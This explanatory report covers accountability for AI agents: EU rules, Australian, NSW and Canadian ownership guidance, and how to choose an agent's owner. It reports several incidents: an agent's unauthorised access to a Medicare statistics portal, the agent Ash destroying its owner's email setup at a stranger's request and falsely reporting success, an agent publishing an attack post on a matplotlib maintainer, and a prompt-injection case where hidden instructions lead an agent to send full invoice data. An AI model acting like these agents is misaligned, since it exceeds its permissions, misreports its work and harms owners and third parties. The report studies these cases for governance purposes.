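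Deployers do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The duties were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers. Private companies also get a grace period for systems already on the market before the relevant date. It lasts until a system's design changes significantly, which may not take long for agents because providers update them often.

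The delay does not affect other laws. Since February 2026, people in the UK have had a right to human review of certain automated decisions about them (Noon, 2026, *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*). The AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system also took effect in August as planned.

### Defective agents and the Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive provides for compensation to injured people, which the AI Act does not. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

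Under the directive, people can claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury, damage to private property, or destruction of data they don't use for work. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, and can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

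If an agent that controls a home's heating switches it off in January and the pipes burst, the householder could claim from the agent's provider under the EU's Product Liability Directive. A company could not use the directive, and nor could a customer who loses only money through a wrong refund. A deployer does not normally count as a manufacturer, but may become one by substantially modifying an agent and putting it into service. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue for negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend mostly on national law.

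### Finance, health care and public administration

In finance, regulators can hold an individual answerable as well as the company. The UK's senior managers regime gives senior people at banks and other financial firms defined responsibilities. Regulators considered adding a separate responsibility for AI, but most feedback was against it. Instead, as Noon reports, they confirmed that the manager responsible for a business area is also responsible for its use of AI. The head of retail lending therefore answers for an agent that assesses loans, even if the IT department chose it.

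That manager answers for a bad loan only if they failed to take reasonable steps to oversee the agent, in which case regulators can investigate and sanction them personally. Formally, the regulators have to prove the failure, but a manager with no record of such steps will find it hard to defend themselves.

In health care, liability usually depends on whether the product was safe and whether the professional care met the required standard. If an agent misreads a scan, the patient may have a claim against its manufacturer, the hospital or the clinician who relied on it. An analysis of AB 316 for the California Legislature gives misdiagnosis as an example of a harm that defendants might blame on an AI system acting independently. Under AB 316, a California hospital can no longer use that argument, but it can still show that its staff took proper care.

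A public body also needs legal authority for the decision itself. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language model, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their yearly earnings and sent them debt notices. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were entitled to benefits. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme's reliance on automated averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. A more accurate program or more careful supervision would not have given the government the legal authority it lacked.

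The commission also wanted senior officials to answer for such schemes after leaving office. It recommended letting the public service commissioner investigate former agency heads, according to The Canberra Times' *The 57 recommendations to make sure robodebt never happens again*. In the EU, the AI Act bars public bodies from using a high-risk system that should be in the EU's register but isn't.

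### What contracts can and cannot shift

A contract between provider and deployer mainly determines who ultimately bears the cost. The provider may promise to reimburse the deployer for certain losses (an indemnity), usually up to a cap. Suppose the shop pays the provider $2,000 a month, and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, or $24,000. A fault in the agent leaks the addresses of 400 customers, and the shop settles their claims for $150 each. The shop pays $60,000 and can recover at most $24,000, or perhaps nothing if the provider is bankrupt.

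The customers never signed that contract, so it does not stop them from suing the shop. The shop could put a disclaimer in its own terms of sale, but consumer law in many countries limits the liability a disclaimer can exclude.

Providers' standard terms often shift risk to the user. Burgess notes that users commonly agree, often with little thought, to use tools at their own risk, which leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. A deployer should therefore check at least the liability cap, what the indemnity excludes, and whether the provider must report faults and hand over logs.

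Some duties stay where the law puts them, whatever the contract says:

- A deployer can pay a vendor to help with oversight under the AI Act, but a regulator can still fine the deployer if the oversight is inadequate.
- A British bank cannot transfer a senior manager's regulatory responsibility to a software company.
- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape a valid claim under the Product Liability Directive.

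A deployer may also have contracts with the websites its agent uses. If the shop has its agent log into a supplier's site to check stock, it may break the site's terms, even though an employee could do the same by hand. Zhang and Xu argue that websites should have to admit agents that act within a user's permissions and pass certain safety checks, but be free to refuse others. Until lawmakers adopt a rule like that, the shop needs to read the supplier's terms.

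### The Medicare breach and the duty to tell people

If the shop's agent leaks a customer's address, existing privacy law applies. In the EU, for example, the shop normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the customer if the risk to them is high. Such laws place the duty on an organisation that handles the leaked data. They work less well when an agent breaks into someone else's system, because the victim may not know about the break-in.

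This happened to the Australian government. During an internal OpenAI test, an agent was looking for figures on public medicine spending. On 18 June 2026 it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished statistics and internal file names, but that the portal held no individual records. OpenAI had built the agent and put it to work, so it was both provider and deployer.

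The government's systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed a public mailbox. The company said it had spent the time since the discovery validating and investigating the facts.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified that the company had been trying to work out what standard to apply. A legal deadline would have settled that, though deadlines don't guarantee prompt reporting. The law allows 30 days just to assess a suspected breach. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, took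 at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Criminal law was also hard to apply, because offences of unauthorised access usually require a person who knew about the access or intended it, and OpenAI described the agent's actions as unintended. The Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

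On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would then need to examine the company's precautions rather than look for someone who intended the break-in. The government also plans a safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties and expects to introduce legislation in 2027. This is a sharp change from December 2025, when its national AI plan dropped proposed mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes.

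A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. They include clear reporting deadlines and accountability when agents do work that people or companies would otherwise do. The committee would also stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, although regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to hide incidents, but some misconduct would be harder to punish.

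None of these proposals is law yet, and the main safety duties would fall on developers of the most advanced models. An ordinary deployer can still learn from OpenAI's delay. A deployer whose agent enters another organisation's system should tell that organisation's security team directly and at once, even before understanding exactly what went wrong.

### Whether an agent could answer for itself

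Holding people responsible works only if a victim can find them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, the victim may have nobody to sue, since the code might come from volunteers around the world, none of whom is clearly at fault.

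Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. The owner of a ship that causes damage may hide behind shell companies in another country, so courts allow a claim against the ship itself and can sell it if the owner does not appear and pay. This does not require anyone to believe the ship is conscious. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or order its software halted. Leibo and colleagues would separate the rights and duties that normally come with personhood, so an agent could make contracts and face sanctions without gaining the right to vote. The agent would first need a stable identity, perhaps through a public register.

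Burgess also thinks the law could extend responsibility to agents where tracing it to people becomes impractical. Burgess suggests the law might treat an agent first as an artefact, later as something like a minor, and then as a responsible individual.

But giving agents legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, because people might use an agent's legal status to protect themselves. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, warned that those who have profited from AI might avoid liability for the harm it causes. For instance, a company could register a risky agent as a separate person with $1,000 in its account. Someone with a $100,000 claim would then recover at most $1,000.

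This is a good reason not to let an agent's liability replace its owner's. It is a weaker reason not to make both liable, since a claim against a ship does not normally release an owner who is personally at fault. But the comparison with ships is imperfect, because a ship is valuable and hard to hide, whereas someone can copy an agent to another country in minutes and leave nothing worth seizing. Lawmakers could deal with many ownerless agents more simply by requiring each agent to have a registered human or corporate sponsor with insurance, and requiring hosting companies to shut down any agent without one. This rule would not reach an agent on servers in a country that refuses to cooperate, but a court judgment against the agent probably wouldn't either.

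## Choosing the accountable person

The law mostly settles which company pays when an agent causes harm. Outside a few fields such as banking, it leaves the company to decide which employee is in charge of the agent. The company should choose that person before the agent starts work, because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to name somebody else.

An accountable owner should meet four conditions:

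- **Authority.** They can change the agent's instructions and permissions, or stop it, without asking anyone first.
- **Knowledge of the work.** They can look at one of the agent's cases and tell whether the result was right. They don't need to understand how the model works, as long as they can call on someone who does.
- **Time.** They have enough hours each week to look at what the agent is doing.
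- **Agreement.** They know what they are taking on, could have refused, and have said yes.

Official guidance supports the first two conditions fairly directly and implies the third. None of the government rules described below requires the owner's agreement. This is a gap, because an owner who learns of the appointment only after an incident will not have been watching the agent.

### Finding the name

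An organisation can find the right person in seven steps:

1. Describe the agent's work without mentioning technology. The shop's agent "decides which customers get their money back".
2. Find the person who would be in charge if employees did that work.
3. Check that this person can stop the agent and cut its permissions. If not, give them that power, or go up the management line to the first person who has it. Going higher than necessary usually means less knowledge of the work and less time.
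4. Show the candidate 20 past cases, five of which contain known mistakes. Someone who misses most of the mistakes can't judge the agent.
5. Estimate the weekly hours the role needs, and take other work off the candidate to free them.
6. Ask for a written acceptance, with the agent's permissions and its errors from the trial attached. The candidate may set conditions, such as a lower refund limit.
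7. Appoint a deputy with the same power to stop the agent.

If nobody qualifies as the accountable person, the organisation can give a knowledgeable person more authority, narrow the agent's job until somebody does, or leave the work with people.

### Four candidates for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,500 complaints a week, and four people might own it.

| Candidate | Can change or stop it? | Can judge a refund? | Has time? | Has agreed? |
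|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who built it | Technically, but can't decide refund policy | No | Until the next project | Yes |
| Supervisor who uses it daily and approves large refunds | No | Yes, better than anyone | No, approvals fill the shift | Nobody asked |
| Head of customer service | Yes | Yes | After handing over some other work | Yes, if the daily limit stays at $2,000 |
| Chief executive | Yes | Only roughly | No | Yes, without reading the details |

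Neither the developer nor the supervisor is a good choice for the accountable person. The developer can switch the agent off in seconds, but has no authority to decide whether a customer with a scratched kettle deserves a full refund, which is not a technical question. The supervisor is the first to see bad refunds, but can only reject them one at a time.

The shop's head of customer service is the best choice, provided they have about four hours a week for the role. Without that time, they would be accountable in name only. Reading 50 randomly chosen cases a week at three minutes each takes two and a half hours, alerts and complaints take another hour, and talking with the developer takes half an hour.

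The head of customer service should answer for what the agent does, because in practice the chief executive would ask that person what happened. The chief executive should answer for whether the shop chose a suitable owner for the agent and gave that owner enough staff.

Who should be accountable depends on the agent and the company. For an agent that restarts faulty servers, the same steps lead to the head of IT. In a shop with five employees, the chief executive may handle complaints personally and pass all four tests.

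### Government rules on ownership

Digital NSW advises agencies to give each agent one accountable owner. The owner comes from the business side if the agent automates a business or customer-facing process, and from IT if it automates systems or infrastructure. An agent that spans both sides, or that works with other agents, gets three people:

- a primary accountable owner, whom the business side usually supplies
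- a secondary responsible owner, usually a member of the IT staff
- a system owner, who oversees workflows that involve several agents.

The guidance doesn't specify who prevails if the three disagree. An agency could decide beforehand that any of them may stop the agent but only the primary owner may restart it.

Digital NSW lists 15 responsibilities for an owner. They include setting limits that the agent cannot change, tracking its activity and costs, keeping a plan for taking over manually, and comparing the results of people alone, the agent alone and both together. Others concern accessibility, staff training and safe communication with other agents. Few people could do all this themselves, so the owner's job is largely to make sure that someone does each part. Digital NSW says the duties should match the agent's risk and warns against delaying experiments unnecessarily.

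It also limits each owner to three to five agents, unless the agency approves an exemption. The guidance gives no evidence for those numbers, but they look sensible for agents like the shop's. Five agents that each need four hours a week would take up half a working week. Under this rule, Stability Solutions, the company with 26 agents, would need six to nine owners. A limit on hours would be more accurate, since five agents that tidy up meeting notes need far less attention than one that pays refunds. But a limit on the number of agents is easier for an auditor to check.

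Australia's federal rules are stricter. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, an *accountable official* answers for how their whole agency carries out the government's AI policy. Below the official, each use of AI within the policy's scope has an *accountable use case owner*, who must register it, assess its impact, monitor it regularly and repeat the assessment when required. Owners should have, or be able to call on, the skills to spot risks, and for high-risk uses they must be able to identify and manage the risks themselves. The standard is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are departments and other bodies that are legally part of the federal government, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's summary page, *Standard for AI accountability* (2025).

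Criterion AGT.1.1 of the DTA's agentic AI addendum requires that a human be accountable for an agent's decisions. The DTA suggests that this accountability should cover decisions an agent reaches over several steps without human involvement, the results of multi-agent systems, and data exchanged with outside systems.

New South Wales assigns an owner to each agent, while the DTA's federal policy requires a separate owner for each use case. Under the federal policy, an agent that answers staff questions about leave and also drafts letters to the public would have two owners. Each would know their own kind of work, which is an advantage. But if the owner for staff questions changes the agent's instructions, the letters may change too, so the agency still needs one person to decide on changes that affect both uses.

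The federal standard also lets agencies split accountability for a single use, for instance between business and technology, and recommends that they consider it. A split can work if the agency writes down what each person answers for. At the shop, the business owner might answer for which refunds the agent should pay and the technical owner for whether the $100 limit works. If the agent pays $400 because nobody told the technical owner about a new type of refund, each could blame the other. Naming a "primary" owner, as in New South Wales, is a simple way to prevent this.

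The Government of Canada pays more attention to absent or departing owners. In its guide, it asks departments to name a role accountable for each agent's outcomes and monitoring, and to appoint a delegate for absences and transitions. Departments should have a clear way to pause or deactivate an agent whose ownership is unclear. When an owner leaves the role, the department or the government, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent as part of the exit process, unless someone else has explicitly taken it over.

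Naming a role instead of a person avoids rewriting the register after every resignation, but a role can be vacant. The shop's agent can pay out up to $2,000 a day without approval. If the head of customer service resigns and the post stays empty for three weeks, the agent could pay out $42,000 while nobody answers for it. The safest register entry includes the role, the person who currently holds it, and the delegate.

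The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) gives departmental chief data officers a leading role in AI policy and adoption, but it doesn't make them the owners of individual agents. A department that listed its chief data officer as the owner of every agent would repeat the mistake of naming the chief executive.

### One owner and four sets of duties at PwC

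PwC Singapore's report-drafting system shows how a single owner can rely on other people without handing over the accountability. IMDA describes four sets of duties:

- The use case owner, who stays accountable throughout, confirms that the system serves a real business need and suits its purpose.
- The technology risk team helps assess security and compliance, and advises on access rights, tools and data sources.
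- The AI Factory chooses the model, writes the prompts, builds the safeguards and watches for changes to the model.
- Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

PwC is right to make the AI Factory responsible for model changes. If a provider updates the model and the drafts get worse, the specialists might notice only that they are making more corrections. A team that watches for updates can link those corrections to the update. PwC also tells the specialists that each draft is a starting point, which makes clear that their professional judgement still counts.

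The case study doesn't mention whether the use case owner can switch the system off. If only the AI Factory can, the owner fails the first condition, even if the two work well together. A company that copies the arrangement should explicitly give the owner that power. It should also decide who is responsible for what when the owner declines a control that the risk team advised. The natural choice is to hold the owner accountable for declining it and the risk team accountable for the quality of its advice.

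### Sub-agents, bought-in agents and personal agents

Canada's rule that an owner also answers for an agent's sub-agents is fair only if the owner can limit what those sub-agents do. The shop could let its agent give sub-agents only the permissions the agent already has, and count their refunds towards the same $2,000 daily limit. Otherwise, ten sub-agents could pay out $20,000 a day when the owner had accepted only $2,000.

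An agent may also rely on another department's agent. Suppose the refund agent asks the warehouse's agent whether a kettle has come back, gets a wrong "yes", and pays the refund. The warehouse manager answers for the wrong information, and the head of customer service answers for letting the refund agent pay on that information alone. Someone also has to answer for how the two agents work together. In New South Wales, that is the system owner's role.

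The owner of a bought-in agent should be the same shop employee who would own it if it were built in-house. A vendor may know the software thoroughly, but it doesn't know the shop's customers and has no authority over the shop's refund policy. Burgess places responsibility for acting on a model's reply with the agent's software, which must also reject a tool's bad results. The shop decides whether to run that software and what it may do, so one of the shop's employees should answer for it. If a tool falls short of the user's expectations, the user stays responsible unless the tool has broken its advertised promises.

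The owner of an agent bought from a vendor usually can't change the model and may not be able to see how the agent works. But the owner can restrict the agent's data, lower its limits or disconnect it. IMDA advises organisations to ask vendors about the agent's capabilities and for security and logging features. If these are missing, organisations should consider another product or a narrower task. An owner who can't get enough information to judge the agent should refuse to accept it.

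Personal agents are easy to overlook because no project team proposed them. An employee might set one up to sort email and answer routine messages from suppliers. That employee is the obvious owner, since nobody else may know the agent exists. Canada's exit rule also applies to personal agents, so the agent should stop when the employee leaves. Without such a rule, it could keep agreeing to delivery dates on the former employee's behalf for months.

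A personal agent can also need a new owner when its use spreads. Canada's guide tells employees to consult experts early in any project with agents, except for research and personal use that doesn't affect clients. The same distinction works for deciding who owns an agent. Once colleagues rely on the agent or it deals with customers, the employee no longer has the authority to answer for it alone, and the department should find an owner by the usual steps.

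### An agent that obeys a stranger

An owner may also have to answer for something an outsider told the agent to do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty researchers tried for two weeks to make AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software for personal AI agents, and had email accounts, long-term memory and almost unrestricted control of a virtual computer. Each agent had an owner, the person who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions.

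A researcher named Natalie asked an agent named Ash, which she did not own, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm. After she confirmed twice, Ash wiped the email software's setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone.

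The owner, Chris, had to reinstall everything. He also found the email still in the mailbox at the email provider, which the reset hadn't touched. The damage was smaller than the paper suggests when it says at one point that Ash deleted the "entire mail server". Ash had broken Chris's setup without deleting the secret, and its report was false. In another test, a different outsider got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

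Shapira and colleagues name five possible culprits but leave open which of them is responsible: the stranger, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software, and the company that trained the model. Under the four conditions, the accountable owner is Chris, because he could have limited what the agent did for strangers. An owner answers for the agent's limits and for putting things right, but other people can still be at fault. Here they include Natalie, who asked for the deletion and approved it, and the developers, whose software made such an open setup possible.

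The experiment was designed to find weaknesses, so it doesn't measure failure rates. The agents refused some suspicious requests, and newer models may refuse more. But Ash stopped to ask for approval before a destructive step and asked the wrong person, which a better model would not necessarily fix. A shop's agent has to take requests from strangers all day, so its owner needs to make sure that no customer can approve an action or change the agent's setup.

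### An agent nobody had claimed

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts. For days nobody knew whose agent it was. Under the account name crabby-rathbun, it had offered the library a small speed improvement (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a person to be involved in new code and had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

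The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. It accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

Shambaugh publicly asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, The Decoder reports in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a social experiment and described supervising it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the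 attack or reading the post beforehand. After the criticism began, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional", and the agent stayed online for six more days.

Nobody has verified this account, but it fits the agent's activity record, which shows that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. Shambaugh, who was the post's target, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all.

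Which of the first two possibilities is true matters a good deal for blame but hardly affects ownership, because in both cases the operator set up the agent and could have stopped it. The operator had the authority an owner needs but spent almost no time on the job. By staying anonymous, the operator has also avoided answering for the result. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner.

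A company can solve its part of the problem without waiting for new laws. Digital NSW's checklist for pilot projects says that people should be able to identify an agent's owner, department and contacts for escalation. If the agent deals with people outside the company, they should be able to do so too, and they need a way to reach a person who can stop the agent.

### The responsibility gap

The procedure so far assumes that somebody can fairly answer for an agent. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for machines that learn, this may be false. The argument runs as follows:

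1. People are responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that says how it will behave. If it behaves that way, the operator has control and answers for the result. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that learns on the job changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
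4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift properly but couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had since adjusted itself. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

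*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Users, developers and deployers all lack complete control, and an agent can stray from what its user asked for because of errors or because outsiders planted instructions. The argument doesn't fit perfectly, since the model inside an agent usually doesn't learn while it works. But providers replace models, agents build up memories, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instruction files. The matplotlib agent's instructions included "Don't stand down", and its operator didn't know when that line had appeared.

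The best reply is that an owner doesn't have to predict each action. The head of customer service can't know which customers will get a wrong refund, but knows that some will, and chose a limit of $2,000 a day with that in mind. Setting the limit gives the owner control over the size of the harm, which is enough to make the owner answerable for the limit. Matthias comes close to this view in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

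Responsibility can mean owing others an explanation or deserving their resentment. Matthias mentions both senses, and it helps to separate them. An owner can explain why the agent was allowed to pay refunds, and can repay the money, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake. Blame requires something more, such as the owner having ignored a warning.

Matthias anticipated another obvious solution, having an expert check every result, and pointed out that this defeats the purpose of some machines. A system that diagnoses cancer in places without a pathologist can't depend on one to approve each diagnosis. This is a good argument against checking everything, but a weaker one against setting limits or checking a sample. For example, a pathologist elsewhere could review 50 diagnoses a month.

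This reply doesn't close the gap if the owner doesn't control the limits, or if nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that no proposed solution to the moral side of the problem has won enough agreement. In practice, an organisation should choose the person who sets the agent's limits, then ask them to describe the worst the agent could do. If they can't, the agent has too much power for anyone to be fairly held accountable for it.

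### The moral crumple zone

A second objection is that even if the organisation can name somebody, that person may be blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology, even if that person had little control over the failure.

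Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the gauge operators had to use instead was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring fault with clogged filters unrepaired. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people's decisions about design and maintenance had made that likely.

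The same thing can happen to a person whose only job is to watch. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. The shop's supervisor, who has to approve 300 refunds in a shift, is in a similar position.

A badly chosen owner is in that position too. If a middle manager's name is in the register but the finance director decides the agent's limits, the manager is there to be blamed. Elish's argument is therefore a strong reason to insist on authority and time, and never to choose someone merely because they are closest to the agent. Two further protections are cheap:

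- If the owner asks for a change and a superior refuses, the refusal goes on record, and the superior answers for its consequences. Should the finance director reject a second reviewer, the finance director explains why after the next bad batch of refunds.
- After an incident, the investigation looks at the design, the staffing and the vendor before it looks at the person who clicked "approve".

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses Elish's phrase for nearly the opposite danger. It argues that rules describing agents as deciding or understanding let accountability shift to software that can't bear it, and it would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent. An organisation can make either mistake, blaming a powerless employee or blaming the machine. But the person who configures an agent may not have chosen its settings. The developer who typed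 in the $100 limit was following a decision by the head of customer service. Responsibility should go to the person who chose the setting, unless the developer entered it wrongly.

### When a committee or the organisation should answer

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives a formal reason to be cautious about making a committee the owner, which many organisations would prefer because it shares the burden. On a common philosophical definition, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it by acting differently. In group decisions, there is often no such person.

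Suppose a committee of five votes unanimously to raise the agent's refund limit to $1,000, and the shop loses a lot of money. Any member can correctly say that voting no would have changed nothing, since the proposal would still have passed four to one. By this definition, nobody is responsible. If the vote had been three to two, each of the three could have stopped it. So the larger the majority, the less any member has to answer for. The definition is too narrow to cover all of responsibility, but it describes the excuse that committee members will give.

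A committee is also slow. If the agent starts emailing the wrong customers at two in the morning, someone has to stop it before the committee can meet.

Committees are better at decisions that affect several departments, such as whether to accept an agent's remaining risks or which of two owners' requests comes first. Even then, one person should answer for carrying out the decision. Australia's standard, for example, lets an agency give an accountable official's duties to the chair of a body. A chair who is accountable for an agent needs the power to stop it without a vote.

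The organisation itself should answer in three situations. It should pay compensation where the law requires it, because a customer shouldn't have to collect money from an employee. If the cause was a decision made above the owner's level, such as a hiring freeze that left nobody to check refunds, the organisation's senior leaders should answer for that decision. And if the owner did the job properly and nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm, the organisation should bear the cost and change the agent without punishing anyone. Matthias observes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. In all three cases, the owner still has to make sure that someone stops the agent, finds out what happened and explains it to the people affected.

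Sometimes an agent's work is so broad that no one person could understand all of it. For example, a hospital agent might schedule operations, order supplies and send bills. The lowest-ranking manager with authority over all three may be the hospital's chief executive, who can't judge an operating schedule and has no time to learn. A committee of the three department heads would have the knowledge, but none of them could change the whole agent alone. It is usually better to split the agent into three, each with narrower permissions and an owner who understands its work.

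## Giving the accountable person control and records

An owner can answer for an agent only if they can direct it while it works and find out afterwards what it did. Directing an agent mostly means approving or refusing its riskier actions and being able to stop it. To find out what it did, the owner needs records that connect each action to a person.

### Writing an approval request

If an agent's approval request describes only its next step, the person approving it may not see the reason to refuse. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows emails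 to the auditor and the file name looks normal, so the user may well approve, even though sending the file breaks the instruction to share only the totals.

Hossain and colleagues recommend that a request include four things:

- The user's original restriction, word for word.
- The exact action, with the real file and recipient. A separate program that records what the agent does should supply these details, because the agent's own account may be wrong.
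- The combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, in one statement.
- Links to the evidence for that statement, with any gaps marked.

If the shop's agent merely asks a supervisor to approve a $400 refund, the supervisor has no reason to refuse. A better request might read:

> Refund $400 to the card ending 4471, which paid for order 5512. The complaint is about order 5521, which another customer paid for. Under the shop's rule, refunds go to the card that paid for the order.

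To test their design, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups and showed each group a different kind of request. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
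| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence design than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. Even with the best design, reviewers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, so an owner shouldn't rely on approval alone to prevent a disaster.

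IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a yes or no on straightforward actions, letting them edit the agent's plan for complex ones, and asking for a written reason for high-risk ones. It also recommends showing reviewers the risk of the action or a confidence score. A confidence score helps only if someone has checked it, for example by confirming that about 90% of refunds marked 90% certain are right.

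### How Tencent's coding agent asks

Software agents often ask people to approve commands they can't easily interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request contained too little information. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

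Tencent addresses this problem in CodeBuddy, the coding agent that can read files freely but needs approval to change them. When CodeBuddy proposes a complex command, it adds an explanation in plain language. In an example from IMDA's case study, CodeBuddy proposes a long command that backs up a database. It tells the engineer that the command will make a full compressed copy without changing the original, where the copy will be saved, and that the engineer will have to enter a password.

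Users and organisations can also set the default level of approval for each project. An internal documentation project might let CodeBuddy make routine edits without asking, while a project with access to passwords or live systems would have stricter settings. Before connecting CodeBuddy to a new server that offers outside tools, an engineer must confirm that the server is trustworthy.

Matching approvals to the project is sensible, because engineers who face fewer trivial requests have more time for the serious ones. However, the explanation in the case study is in the first person, which suggests that the agent wrote it. If hidden instructions have misled the agent, its explanation may be misleading too. The example also doesn't mention that anyone who can open the backup folder will be able to copy the entire database, a risk that a good reviewer would want to know about. The case study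 includes no figures on how many bad commands engineers caught.

### How well people review agents

The most detailed data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

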